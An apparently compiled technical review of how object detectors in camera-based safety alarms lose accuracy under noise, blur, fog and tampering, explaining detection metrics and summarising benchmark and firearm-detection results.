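# Robustness of Video Object Detectors to Corrupted or Manipulated Camera Input

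## How a camera alarm works and how its errors are counted

A camera alarm uses a computer to analyse live video and alerts someone when a chosen thing appears, such as a person inside a machine's danger zone, a worker without a helmet, a weapon or smoke. Its main component is an object detector, a neural network that takes in an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label, such as "person", and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. In *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) describe workplace detectors as a first line of defence against dangerous contact between people and machines. Two of the three work at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health.

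*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers typically train and score these networks on clean, well-exposed pictures. Footage from a camera above a loading bay, however, contains fog, glare, compression damage and occasional frozen frames. Robustness is the extent to which a detector keeps finding the right objects in such footage. Judging it requires knowing where a picture can go wrong on its way to the detector and what the published scores count.

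### From the lens to the person who responds

Light passes through the lens, and usually a mosaic of colour filters, onto a sensor that records one brightness value per pixel. The image signal processor (ISP), a chip or program in the camera, turns these raw readings into a picture by filling in the missing colours, setting the white balance, adjusting brightness and smoothing out noise. An encoder then compresses the video by storing some frames complete (I-frames) and the rest (P- and B-frames) as differences from other frames. Damage to one I-frame can therefore spread to every frame that depends on it.

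The network carries the stream to a computer, where a decoder rebuilds the frames and software resizes each one to the detector's input size. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) describes a small, fully local system with an input size of 640 × 640 pixels. If the camera records at 1920 × 1080 and the software keeps the proportions, every length shrinks to a third, so a distant worker 30 pixels wide in the original frame is 10 pixels wide in the detector's input.

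Most detectors produce far more boxes than there are objects, so two filters remove the excess. The confidence threshold discards every box that scores below a set value. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. When two workers stand close together, NMS can delete the correct box for one of them.

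The remaining boxes go to the alarm rule. An alarm triggered by every detected person would go off all day, so the rule adds a place, a direction or a duration. The Slovenian edition of the international test standard IEC 62676-6, SIST's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), has separate tests for line crossing, intrusion, movement in the wrong direction, loitering and unattended objects. Some rules also require detections to agree over several frames. A person then has to notice the alert and act on it.

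Correct detections can still be lost or delayed before they reach the operator. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system for several kinds of threat, stores each detection with its box, score, time and camera, and the operator's screen fetches new results every 1.5 seconds. The system in *On-Device Generative AI* uses a language model to write the alert text, and events wait for it in a queue that holds two events. When the queue is full, the software silently drops further events.

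Slow processing also causes missed detections. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* reports 7 to 12 frames a second with a small accelerator chip, but about two seconds a frame on the ordinary processor, long enough for someone to run through the view between two processed frames. Other designs save time by running the detector on selected frames only. In *CoDecide* (2026), the detector takes 40 milliseconds a frame, and the software carries its boxes to the frames in between using motion vectors, the encoder's record of how blocks of the image moved. A worker missed in a selected frame would then have no box in the neighbouring frames either.

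Becker and colleagues group unintended faults by four origins: the environment, the lens and sensor, the ISP and encoder, and the transfer of data through the system. The table uses the same order, adds the computer that runs the detector, and lists deliberate changes alongside the faults.

| Where it enters | Unintended | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Scene and air | Fog, snow, darkness, flickering lamps | Printed patterns, disguises |
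| Lens and sensor | Dirt, defocus, motion blur, noise, sensor damage | Covering, dazzling or turning the camera |
| ISP and encoder | Wrong white balance or brightness, ghosting, compression blocks | Changed camera settings |
| Network and system | Dropped or repeated frames, lost I-frames, memory faults | Looped or replaced video, patterns added to the pixels |
| Detector's computer | Bit flips, overload, full alert queue | Altered model weights or thresholds |

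The cause of blur matters even when the pictures look alike. Defocus depends on the aperture and the distance of the object, motion blur depends on movement during the exposure, and smoothing by the ISP often affects the whole picture evenly. Becker and colleagues warn that a detector that works on artificial Gaussian blur may still fail on the other kinds. Many laboratory tests have a related weakness because they add damage to the finished picture, whereas in a real camera the ISP and the encoder both change the sensor noise. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) therefore simulates poor light, weather, blur and sensor faults in the raw data, and leaves out faults that the ISP causes, such as a wrong white balance.

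In the last row of the table, the picture is good but the hardware that runs the detector is faulty. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) simulated memory errors in this hardware and found that a single flipped bit could produce more than 100 false boxes in one image or remove about 90% of the correct ones.

### How a detector arrives at its boxes

In two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, a region proposal network marks areas that probably contain an object, and a second network classifies each area and refines its box. Mask R-CNN adds a pixel-by-pixel outline of each object. One-stage detectors, most notably the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once"), predict boxes and classes in one pass. *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025), a survey of detectors for very small devices, reports that one-stage models are usually faster but may be slightly less accurate.

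DETR, the "detection transformer", uses attention, a mechanism that weighs every part of the image against every other part. According to *Cost-Efficient Multi-Scale Fovea for Semantic-Based Visual Search Attention* (2026), DETR can model how objects relate across the whole scene, whereas YOLO relies mainly on local features such as edges and textures. DETR returns a fixed number of predictions, and its training pairs each real object with exactly one of them, so DETR, like its faster descendant RT-DETR, does not need NMS.

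Most of what the literature calls video detection is image detection repeated on each frame. Jacob and colleagues attack "video" detection, but their target, Mask R-CNN, processes each frame separately. Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *OD-VIRAT*, cut 260 surveillance videos into single images before training and testing any model. One exception is the TransVOD series, described in *Deep Learning Perspective of Scene Understanding in Autonomous Robots* (2025), which combines information about objects across frames. A frame-by-frame detector keeps no information from earlier frames, so it can report a worker in one frame, miss him in the next and report him again in the third, even though he has hardly moved.

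### What counts as an error

To score a detector, people first draw the correct boxes by hand; these are the ground truth. A program then compares them with the detector's boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. The usual requirement is 0.5, which is stricter than it sounds. A box of the right size falls below 0.5 if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width, which is 10 pixels for a figure 30 pixels wide.

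A box of the right class that meets the requirement is a true positive (TP). A box that matches no object is a false positive (FP), and so is a second box on an object that already has one. An object without a matching box is a false negative (FN). *VATLD* (2020), a study of traffic light detection, notes that true negatives, meaning background where the detector correctly put no box, are normally not counted. An image has no natural number of places where a box might have been. The omission matters for alarms because they run mostly on scenes where nothing is wrong, and a thousand hours of such scenes without a false box would not change precision or recall.

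Three measures follow from the counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported boxes that are correct.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector found.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Suppose a set of frames shows 100 workers, and the detector returns 90 correct boxes and 10 false ones. All three measures are 90%. Then the lens fogs up, and 40 of the correct boxes disappear.

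| Invented case | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 40 correct boxes vanish | 50 | 10 | 50 | 83.3% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 40 correct boxes slip below the IoU limit | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The detector now misses half the workers, but precision has dropped by less than seven points. If the fog had also removed the ten false boxes, precision would have risen to 100%. A supplier who quotes only precision can therefore make a detector that misses nearly everyone look excellent. In the last row, a misplaced box counts as both a false positive and a missed worker, although an alarm that only needs to detect whether anyone is in the room would have worked just as well.

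F1 avoids the first trap, but it treats a missed worker and a false box as equally bad. A detector that finds 90 of 100 workers and adds 50 false boxes has an F1 of 75%, and so does one that finds 60 and adds none. Near a machine that can crush a hand, missing a worker is worse than raising a false alarm. But if guards switch off alarms that sound too often, it isn't obvious which detector is the better choice.

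All three measures are calculated at a single confidence threshold. At a lower threshold, the detector generally finds more real objects but also reports more false ones. Average precision (AP) covers the whole range of thresholds by measuring the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves from high to low. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the classes. mAP50 accepts boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. The stricter mAP50:95 also averages over ten IoU limits, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

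The choice of mAP variant changes the score considerably. Ullah and colleagues tested detectors on the 2,786 daytime test images of the smaller *OD-VIRAT* set. The largest version of YOLOX, a one-stage detector, scored 52.9% by mAP50:95 and 78.7% by mAP50. The best model, a version of Deformable DETR, scored 75.0% by mAP50:95 and 93.3% by mAP50. Its mAP50:95 was 97.5% for large objects and 64.9% for small ones, and people often appear small in a view from a rooftop.

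mAP is also a poor guide to an alarm's performance because it describes a detector over all thresholds, while an installed system runs at one. Two detectors with the same mAP can miss very different numbers of people at the threshold an operator sets. In their comparison of detectors, Becker and colleagues kept every box with a score above 0.001, which is sensible for drawing the full curve but would be unusable in a control room. In its British guidance on live face recognition, a related technology, the College of Policing likewise says that one adjustable threshold directly affects both true and false alerts.

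Errors can be counted per object, per image or per event. *Hardware faults that matter* argues that average precision measures vulnerability per object, although the number of images containing a dangerous error may matter more for a safety function. Frame-level figures count errors per image, while event-level figures count them per incident that should raise one alarm. A man who climbs a fence for ten seconds in front of a camera running at 25 frames a second is one event spread over 250 frames. The British government tested alarm systems by event years before neural networks became dominant in the field. The Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) User Guide* (2011), since withdrawn, set out a procedure for event scenarios such as an intruder in an empty "sterile zone", a parked vehicle or abandoned baggage, each with about 24 hours of footage.

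### Accident and intent

A corruption is an unintended change to the image, while a manipulation is deliberate. The two can look the same, since a spider's web and a strip of tape both block a lens, but the difference matters greatly for testing. Fog does not depend on which detector is running, so a good sample of foggy frames gives a fair estimate of the average loss. An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone computes to make a model fail. The attacker searches for the worst case, so good results under random noise, even strong noise, give no assurance against it. Becker and colleagues leave adversarial perturbations out of their benchmark because they differ so much from corruptions in nature and purpose.

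How dangerous an attacker is depends on what he knows about the model and what he can tamper with. With the model's weights, he can calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift the detector's output. Jacob and colleagues averaged this calculation over the frames of a clip to produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern added unchanged to every frame. Applying the finished pattern requires access to the video stream but no further access to the model. The method assumes a stationary camera.

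An attacker who receives only the outputs can submit altered images and see how the boxes and scores change. Jacob and colleagues cite a 2020 attack by Wang and colleagues on such "black-box" detectors. An attacker who has access to the video stream but knows nothing about the model can use cruder methods, such as freezing the picture or playing yesterday's recording. Someone who controls only the scene can wear or carry something to mislead the detector. In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed printed patches to hide people from the person detectors in surveillance cameras. A patch is less reliable than a change to the pixels because it has to work despite variations in distance, angle, light and compression, but it doesn't require breaking into the system.

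Attackers often don't need inside access to know a detector's weights. *On-Device Generative AI* uses a particular YOLO model because the chip's manufacturer supplies it ready to run, and Becker and colleagues tested detectors with pretrained weights that anyone can download. If an installer uses such a model unchanged, an outsider who guesses which one it is can prepare an attack at home.

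## Noise, blur and bad weather: how much detection is lost

Bad weather and poor light affect a detector only by changing the pixel values it receives. Researchers usually measure this effect by adding artificial noise, blur or weather to clean photographs and comparing the detector's mAP before and after. In studies since 2019, detectors have kept from about a fifth to well over four fifths of their mAP, depending on the detector, the kind of corruption and the size of the objects.

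### What each condition does to the picture

Light arrives as separate photons, and their number varies at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the typical fluctuation is √N, so a pixel with 10,000 photons is off by about 1% and a pixel with 100 is off by about 10%. The camera's electronics add more noise. In low light, the camera can amplify the weak signal, which also amplifies the noise, or keep the shutter open longer, which blurs whatever moves. There is also little difference in brightness between a person and the background in dark scenes.

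Defocus spreads each point of the scene over a small disc. Motion blur smears it along a line whose length is the object's speed across the picture multiplied by the exposure time. If a person half a metre wide spans 30 pixels and runs across the view at 5 metres a second, he moves 300 pixels a second. An exposure of 1/25 of a second smears him over 12 pixels, and a daylight exposure of 1/1000 of a second over less than one.

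Fog scatters some of the object's light away from the camera and scatters other light towards it. The usual model for the brightness I of a pixel is

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the brightness without fog, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance in metres and β the density of the fog. At β = 0.02 per metre, an object keeps 37% of its contrast at 50 metres and 14% at 100 metres. Snowflakes hide parts of the object and add bright spots and streaks with edges of their own.

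These changes affect the first stage of detection, in which the backbone, the large first part of the network, turns pixels into features. Features are numbers that represent edges and textures in the early layers, and shapes and parts of objects in the deeper ones. The early layers compare neighbouring pixels. Noise adds differences that aren't in the scene, blur removes real differences, and fog reduces them. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) plotted the features of clean and heavily pixelated pictures on two-dimensional maps. The two sets of points were separate in the early layers and overlapped more in the deeper ones. This held for several detectors, although judging overlap on such a map is partly subjective.

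The total change in pixel values is a poor predictor of how much a corruption harms detection. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) found that corruptions with larger pixel errors tended to harm the detector slightly less (a weak correlation of 0.45 between pixel error and the share of its score that the detector kept). Fog and extra brightness change the whole picture but leave local structure intact. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, drastically reduces detection performance even though it changes few pixels.

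Small objects are the easiest to miss in a corrupted image. On a large figure, random errors partly cancel out as the network combines many pixels, and a head or an arm may stay recognisable when the rest does not. Backbones commonly merge blocks of 8 × 8 pixels or more into one position, so a figure 10 pixels wide covers little more than one position across. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Pathak and colleagues found that detection held up better under pixelation for objects larger than 96 × 96 pixels than for objects smaller than 32 × 32. Detectors also did well on pictures with a single object and began to do worse with more than three. Object size may partly explain this too, since a lone object often fills much of the frame. Surprisingly, overlap between objects made hardly any difference.

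### The standard test

Michaelis and colleagues built their test from 15 corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed for image classifiers. There are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital changes (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each is applied at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the test set. Developers may not train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar damage. They can use four other corruptions for tuning.

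If P(c,s) is the detector's score under corruption c at severity s, the mean performance under corruption is

mPC = (1/Nc) Σc (1/Ns) Σs P(c,s)

with Nc = 15 corruptions and Ns = 5 severities. The relative performance under corruption is the share of the clean score that remains:

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

A small invented case with two corruptions shows the arithmetic. The detector's clean mAP is 50.

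| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 48 | 46 | 44 | 41 | 36 | 43 |
| Gaussian noise | 44 | 38 | 29 | 17 | 7 | 27 |

The mPC is (43 + 27) / 2 = 35, and the rPC is 35 / 50 = 70%, but under the strongest noise the detector keeps only 14% of its clean score. The mPC gives every corruption the same weight, so for a camera in a dark warehouse, where fog never occurs, 27 is a better estimate than 35.

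A detector with a high rPC can still perform poorly. If its score falls from 20 on clean images to 16 on corrupted ones, its rPC is 80%, but it is still far worse in fog and noise than the detector in the table. Michaelis and colleagues therefore rank detectors by mPC and also report rPC and the clean score.

### What detectors lose

The first results, from 2019, are now mainly of historical interest. When images were corrupted, Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, a common convolutional backbone, kept 60% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC, a set of fairly simple photographs. It kept 50% on COCO, where mAP fell from 36.3 to 18.2, and 33% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects. Later papers often give the share kept as "30 to 60%".

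In the COCO tests by Michaelis and colleagues, Faster R-CNN lost about 18 points with each of four backbones, from the weakest to the strongest. Hybrid Task Cascade, the best detector of the time, also lost 18 points, from 50.6 to 32.7. It kept a larger share of its clean score than the others (an rPC of 65%) because it started from a higher score. Detectors that had gained their clean accuracy from a more elaborate final stage, such as Cascade R-CNN, lost about 20 points and stayed at an rPC of 50%.

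DetecBench, the detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), is a much larger comparison. It covers 61 detectors, the newest from January 2024, at severity 3. Besides the 15 standard corruptions it uses "3D" versions, which take account of depth, so that fog thickens with distance. Its main measure is the lowest mAP under any single corruption:

GAM₃ = min over c of P(c,3)

Every detector did very badly by this measure. Under most corruptions, scores were clearly lower than on clean pictures but still usable. The detectors seemed to fail completely under 3D fog and 3D motion blur, including blur from movement both across the picture and along the line of sight.

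The *OD-VIRAT* benchmark is more relevant to fixed cameras. Ullah and colleagues corrupted its daytime rooftop footage with Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and elastic distortion at all five severities. The table gives mAP50:95 for detectors initialized from pretrained weights. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores, with small and large objects scored separately.

| Detector | Clean mAP | mPC | Kept, all objects | Kept, small | Kept, large |
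|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX Nano | 31.2 | 15.7 | 50% | 48% | 26% |
| YOLOX Large | 52.9 | 41.1 | 78% | 80% | 72% |
| RTMDet Tiny | 27.1 | 13.6 | 50% | 46% | 36% |
| RTMDet Large | 59.2 | 47.0 | 79% | 77% | 86% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 70.8 | 44.8 | 63% | 61% | 74% |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 53.3 | 34.3 | 64% | 63% | 70% |
| Deformable DETR, two-stage | 75.0 | 49.0 | 65% | 47% | 89% |

On clean images, Deformable DETR leads RTMDet Large, a fast one-stage detector, by almost 16 mAP points. Under corruption the lead shrinks to 2 points, so clean mAP greatly overstates its advantage in bad conditions. Deformable DETR also shows the weakness on small objects most clearly, keeping 89% of its score on large objects but less than half on small ones. However, both YOLOX models and RTMDet Tiny lose a larger share of their score on large objects than on small ones, perhaps because they found few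 small ones to begin with.

These figures call for some caution. The test images were sampled at about one frame per second from 52 videos of eight scenes, so many are nearly identical. The training videos cover the same scenes, as they would for a camera tuned to its own view but not for one used without such tuning. The text of *OD-VIRAT* also gives lower losses, such as 11.7% for RTMDet Large, but that is the average drop in points over six versions of mAP. The relative loss in mAP50:95 is 21%.

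The newest results concern open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object a user names in text, such as "person without a helmet", without being trained on that class. Pathak and colleagues tested six families of these detectors on COCO with air turbulence, motion blur and pixelation. They pixelated a picture at severity s by shrinking each side by a factor of 2^s and enlarging it again, which resembles the loss of detail in a distant object. YOLO-World Large fell from 45.4 mAP on clean pictures to 10.1, while GLIP-T fell from 46.6 to 26.2 and the largest version of GLEE fell from 61.7 to 51.8.

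Adding hints about low resolution to GLIP's text prompts barely changed the results of a related test, which involved matching captions to pictures.

### Whether larger and newer models lose less

Larger models usually lose less accuracy, but size explains only part of the difference. Across the open-vocabulary detectors, the correlation between model size and the share of mAP kept on COCO was 0.68 for pixelation and 0.78 for turbulence. The backbone mattered most, and detectors with similar backbones kept similar shares even when the rest of the design differed. Backbones with more layers did slightly better. The amount of pretraining data correlated more weakly with robustness, at 0.35 to 0.42.

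GLEE's versions can be compared fairly directly because they share a training scheme. The small version, with a ResNet backbone, kept 50% of its mAP on pixelated pictures, while the largest, with a deep transformer backbone, kept 84%. In DetecBench, transformer backbones, which use attention, were also generally more robust than convolutional ones, though the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt-B was nearly as robust. Even recent designs such as DINO and Co-DETR did very poorly under corruption when they used the older ResNet-50. The number of parameters had only a moderate effect.

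A detector's age is a weaker guide to its robustness. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that clean scores have risen faster over the years than scores under corruption. In the *OD-VIRAT* table, RetinaNet, a 2017 design, has a higher mPC than the newer YOLOX Large, although it loses a larger share of its clean score. Clean mAP correlates strongly with mAP under corruption across many detectors, but it can be a very poor guide when comparing a particular pair, such as YOLO-World and GLIP-T. The small, fast models that a buyer would need for a cheap camera also tend to lose the most accuracy under corruption.

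### Artificial and real bad weather

All these losses come from damage added by software. To test whether real weather has the same effect, Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images from BDD100K, a large driving-video dataset, and tested it on 725 images for each kind of weather. It kept 99% of its clear-weather mAP in rain and 85% in snow. A version trained on daytime images kept 72% of its daytime mAP at night.

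These losses are much smaller than those in the artificial test, but the comparison makes the detector look more robust than it is. Many pictures labelled "rainy" show only a wet road. The clear and snowy pictures also show different streets and traffic, so weather isn't the only difference between them. The validation set had only 13 pictures of real fog, too few to test.

Foggy Cityscapes simulates fog using the distance of each object. On it, Faster R-CNN kept 83% of its mAP at a fog density of β = 0.005 per metre, 69% at 0.01 and 51% at 0.02. In DetecBench, which also uses depth-aware fog, nearly every detector failed at severity 3. The difference may come from the density of the fog or from the scenes. Either way, "robust to fog" has no clear meaning unless the density and the distance are stated.

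The evidence is better that the artificial test ranks detectors in roughly the right order. Michaelis and colleagues raised the mPC on Cityscapes from 12.2 to 17.2 by changing the training images (a method covered in the later section on training). The same change also improved detection in real rain, snow and darkness, though only by 0.4 to 1.0 points.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* compared artificial corruptions with ACDC, a set of real street pictures taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. Models' average scores under the artificial corruptions correlated very strongly with their scores on the real pictures. Artificial snow alone also predicted the real results well, but artificial fog and brightness each predicted them only weakly. The paper concludes that researchers no longer need to collect pictures in bad weather. That conclusion is too strong for safety cameras, because the comparison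 used only segmentation models, which label every pixel, and no detectors. Even a perfect correlation would only help researchers choose the better model, and they would still need another way to estimate how many workers it would miss in fog.

Pathak and colleagues mapped the network's features and found that real overcast pictures from BDD100K formed a separate group, while rain and snow pictures mostly mixed with the rest. They chose turbulence and motion blur as artificial stand-ins because these produced similar patterns. This is a sensible way to choose test corruptions, but two conditions can shift the features similarly and still cause different errors.

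### What "severity 3" means

Becker and colleagues compared damaged COCO pictures with the originals to check whether level 3 is equally bad for every corruption, as the severity scale suggests. Their measures included PSNR, which is based on the average squared error per pixel. Lower values mean more damage, and a value of 20 decibels corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of the full brightness range. They also used LPIPS, which uses a trained network to estimate how different two pictures look. Higher LPIPS values mean more damage.

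| Corruption | PSNR at severity 1 / 3 / 5 | LPIPS at severity 1 / 3 / 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 / 15.8 / 10.6 | 0.33 / 0.51 / 0.66 |
| Motion blur | 23.8 / 20.2 / 18.5 | 0.20 / 0.36 / 0.46 |
| Fog | 13.9 / 12.3 / 11.8 | 0.21 / 0.31 / 0.40 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 / 26.7 / 24.4 | 0.22 / 0.29 / 0.42 |
| Elastic distortion | 14.4 / 18.7 / 18.2 | 0.42 / 0.21 / 0.40 |

Measured by LPIPS, the strongest JPEG compression degrades an image about as much as Gaussian noise at severity 2. At severity 3, fog is worse than noise by PSNR but much milder by LPIPS. Elastic distortion, which warps the image, is weaker at severity 3 than at severity 1. A ranking of corruptions at "severity 3" therefore partly reflects the settings a programmer chose for each corruption. The same applies to the failures under 3D fog and motion blur in DetecBench.

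Becker and colleagues compared two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5 and found that the levels didn't match. One program was written to stress-test classifiers, the other to study how people judge image quality. In the paper's test of YOLOv10-m, a mid-sized one-stage detector, the stress-test corruptions generally reduced mAP more than image-quality distortions at the same nominal level.

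The proposed classification keeps the grouping of corruptions by origin and adds a label for the visible effect, such as noise, blur, colour or occlusion, and the measured strength at every level. This makes test results easier to compare, but the levels still don't show how much a corruption impairs detection, since neither PSNR nor LPIPS measures how hard an image is for a detector. Both metrics also need the undamaged original, which is unavailable for real footage of a foggy yard. The classification also has to simplify mixed cases, and its main experiments apply one corruption at a time, although a camera on a winter night may face darkness, noise, motion blur and snow at once.

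Elastic distortion also moves the objects in the picture, but the benchmark of Becker and colleagues leaves the ground-truth boxes where they were. A detector that correctly locates a displaced person therefore loses points. If *OD-VIRAT* also left its boxes unchanged, part of the loss in its table is measurement error, and small objects would be affected most because the same shift lowers their IoU more.

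### What a score for separate pictures leaves out

mAP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not on their size. Suppose fog halves the score of every box. The order stays the same and mAP doesn't change at all, yet an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 now discards every box and stays silent. None of the benchmarks here reports precision and recall at a fixed threshold as its main result.

The average over classes can also hide a large loss in an important class. *OD-VIRAT* has five classes: people, bicycles, cars, other vehicles and objects that people carry. If a detector missed most people in snow but still detected cars well, the mean would fall only modestly.

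Tests on separate images also don't show how long a detector keeps missing an object. Sensor noise changes from frame to frame, so a detector that misses a worker in one frame may find him in the next. Fog or a badly focused lens stays much the same for hours and can hide the same worker in every frame. Even at equal mAP, noise may therefore only delay an alarm briefly, while fog or blur may prevent it.

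## How precision, recall and F1 change in safety detectors

Developers usually choose a detector's confidence threshold using good-quality images. Do and Pham (2026), in *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones*, trained a YOLOv8 helmet detector on images that were neither very blurred nor taken from far away. They found that F1 peaked at 94% with a threshold of 0.444, while precision reached 100% only at 0.911. These values hold for images of similar quality. When image quality drops, the detector's confidence scores change but the threshold stays fixed.

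### Why recall usually falls first

Corral-Sanz et al. (2024), in *On the influence of artificially distorted images in firearm detection performance*, added salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise to a photograph of two handguns and used a threshold of 0.5. With 1% of the pixels turned black or white, the detector gave the handguns scores of 0.7 and 0.9. With 2%, it missed the first and gave the second a score of 0.81. With 5%, it missed both.

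False boxes tend to lose score as well, so precision can stay high while this happens. Suppose a disturbance leaves a fraction a of the correct boxes above the threshold and multiplies the number of false boxes by b. If P is the old precision, then

new recall = a × old recall

new precision = P / (P + (b/a)(1 − P))

Recall falls in proportion to the correct boxes lost, whatever happens to the false ones. Precision depends only on its old value and the ratio b/a. If correct and false boxes disappear at the same rate, precision stays the same, even when the detector misses nearly every object. Precision rises if the false boxes disappear faster, and falls if they disappear more slowly or if the disturbance creates new ones.

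### The firearm test

Corral-Sanz et al. measured these changes on 892 still photographs containing 1,024 weapons. They used YOLOv5m, the medium-sized model in a family released in 2020, so the absolute scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. They trained it on undistorted pictures and distorted only the test images. They counted a detection as correct if its IoU was at least 0.45.

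The table gives their counts for most of the settings, with precision, recall and F1 recalculated from those counts.

| Change to the test images | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 848 | 73 | 176 | 92.1% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Noise, 1% of pixels | 576 | 56 | 448 | 91.1% | 56.3% | 69.6% |
| Noise, 2% | 401 | 42 | 623 | 90.5% | 39.2% | 54.7% |
| Noise, 5% | 157 | 22 | 867 | 87.7% | 15.3% | 26.1% |
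| One black square, 30% of the image | 760 | 240 | 264 | 76.0% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| Three black squares, 10% each | 827 | 193 | 197 | 81.1% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Gaussian blur, kernel 3 | 843 | 53 | 181 | 94.1% | 82.3% | 87.8% |
| Gaussian blur, kernel 13 | 792 | 58 | 232 | 93.2% | 77.3% | 84.5% |
| Darkening, γ = 1.5 | 833 | 44 | 191 | 95.0% | 81.3% | 87.6% |
| Darkening, γ = 3 | 736 | 55 | 288 | 93.0% | 71.9% | 81.1% |
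| Darkening, γ = 5 | 568 | 63 | 456 | 90.0% | 55.5% | 68.6% |
| Shrinking, nearest neighbour | 485 | 43 | 539 | 91.9% | 47.4% | 62.5% |
| Shrinking, bilinear | 774 | 53 | 250 | 93.6% | 75.6% | 83.6% |

With 5% noise, the detector keeps only 19% of its correct detections, but precision falls by just over four points because 70% of the false detections also disappear. An operator who judged the system by its on-screen alerts would see far fewer of them but notice almost nothing wrong with those that remained.

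Mild blur and mild darkening slightly improve precision and F1. They remove 20 to 29 false boxes and only 5 to 15 correct ones.

The darkening raises each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power γ. At γ = 5, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.03, which is nearly black. The darkening adds none of the sensor noise of a real night scene, so it probably understates how much detection performance drops at night.

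For the shrinking test, Corral-Sanz et al. halved the height and width of each picture and enlarged it again. The detector missed 539 weapons after nearest-neighbour enlargement, which copies pixels into visible blocks, and 250 after bilinear enlargement, which blends neighbouring pixels. Surveillance software also resizes frames, so an installer can greatly reduce recall through a setting that seems unrelated to safety.

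Some of the paper's overall figures differ from those in the table because they average the handgun and long-gun scores. For undistorted images, the paper gives a precision of 95.5% and an F1 of 89.0%, compared with 92.1% and 87.2% from the counts. Averaging explains only part of the difference in precision. The class scores imply about 38 false positives, roughly half the 73 in the count, so the two sets of figures may come from different settings. The paper's summary also gives an F1 "degradation" of 270.8% under noise, which is the drop divided by the noisy score. Dividing by the clean score, as is usual, gives 73%, or 70% from the counts.

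### When false detections multiply

The black squares instead increase the number of false boxes. One square covering 30% of the image raises it from 73 to 240, while the number of missed weapons rises only from 176 to 264. Some of these errors may be linked. If a square hides half a rifle, the detector may draw its box around only the visible half or mistake that half for a handgun. Either error counts as both a false positive and a miss. Even if each newly missed weapon produced one such box, that would explain only 88 of the 167 additional false positives. The edges and corners of the squares may account for others. Three smaller squares covering the same total area reduce recall less, presumably because they seldom hide most of a weapon.

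Reflections can greatly reduce both precision and recall. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors on people in drone photographs, with nine artificial disturbances at three strengths. Each detector's threshold was set where F1 peaked on clean validation images and kept for every test. On SARD, a set of pictures of actors playing injured or lost people, strong glare from water cut the recall of Faster R-CNN from 87.9% to 62.9% and raised false positives from 33 to 655. Precision fell from 96.7% to 51.3%, so nearly half the boxes an operator had to check were wrong.

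Whether a disturbance removes or adds detections also depends on what the detector is designed to find. Fog hides people, but it looks like smoke. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, examined two public detectors on undegraded photographs from D-Fire, a fire and smoke collection. The highest-scoring false alarms from one, a YOLOv8n, included a foggy forest and clouds over mountains. A smoke detector on a foggy hillside may therefore raise more false alarms while a person detector detects fewer people.

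### Handguns, long guns and the size of the object

Handguns were harder to detect than long guns in every comparison Corral-Sanz et al. made on their main test set, except for one implausible value in the occlusion results. They attribute this to handguns being smaller and more varied. The table shows recall and, in brackets, the share of clean recall that remains.

| Change to the test images | Handguns | Long guns |
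|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 92.2% |
| Noise, 5% | 5.0% (7%) | 25.3% (27%) |
| One black square, 30% | 61.8% (83%) | 82.0% (89%) |
| Gaussian blur, kernel 13 | 65.9% (89%) | 87.1% (94%) |
| Darkening, γ = 5 | 50.6% (68%) | 60.4% (66%) |
| Shrinking, nearest neighbour | 41.8% (56%) | 53.0% (57%) |

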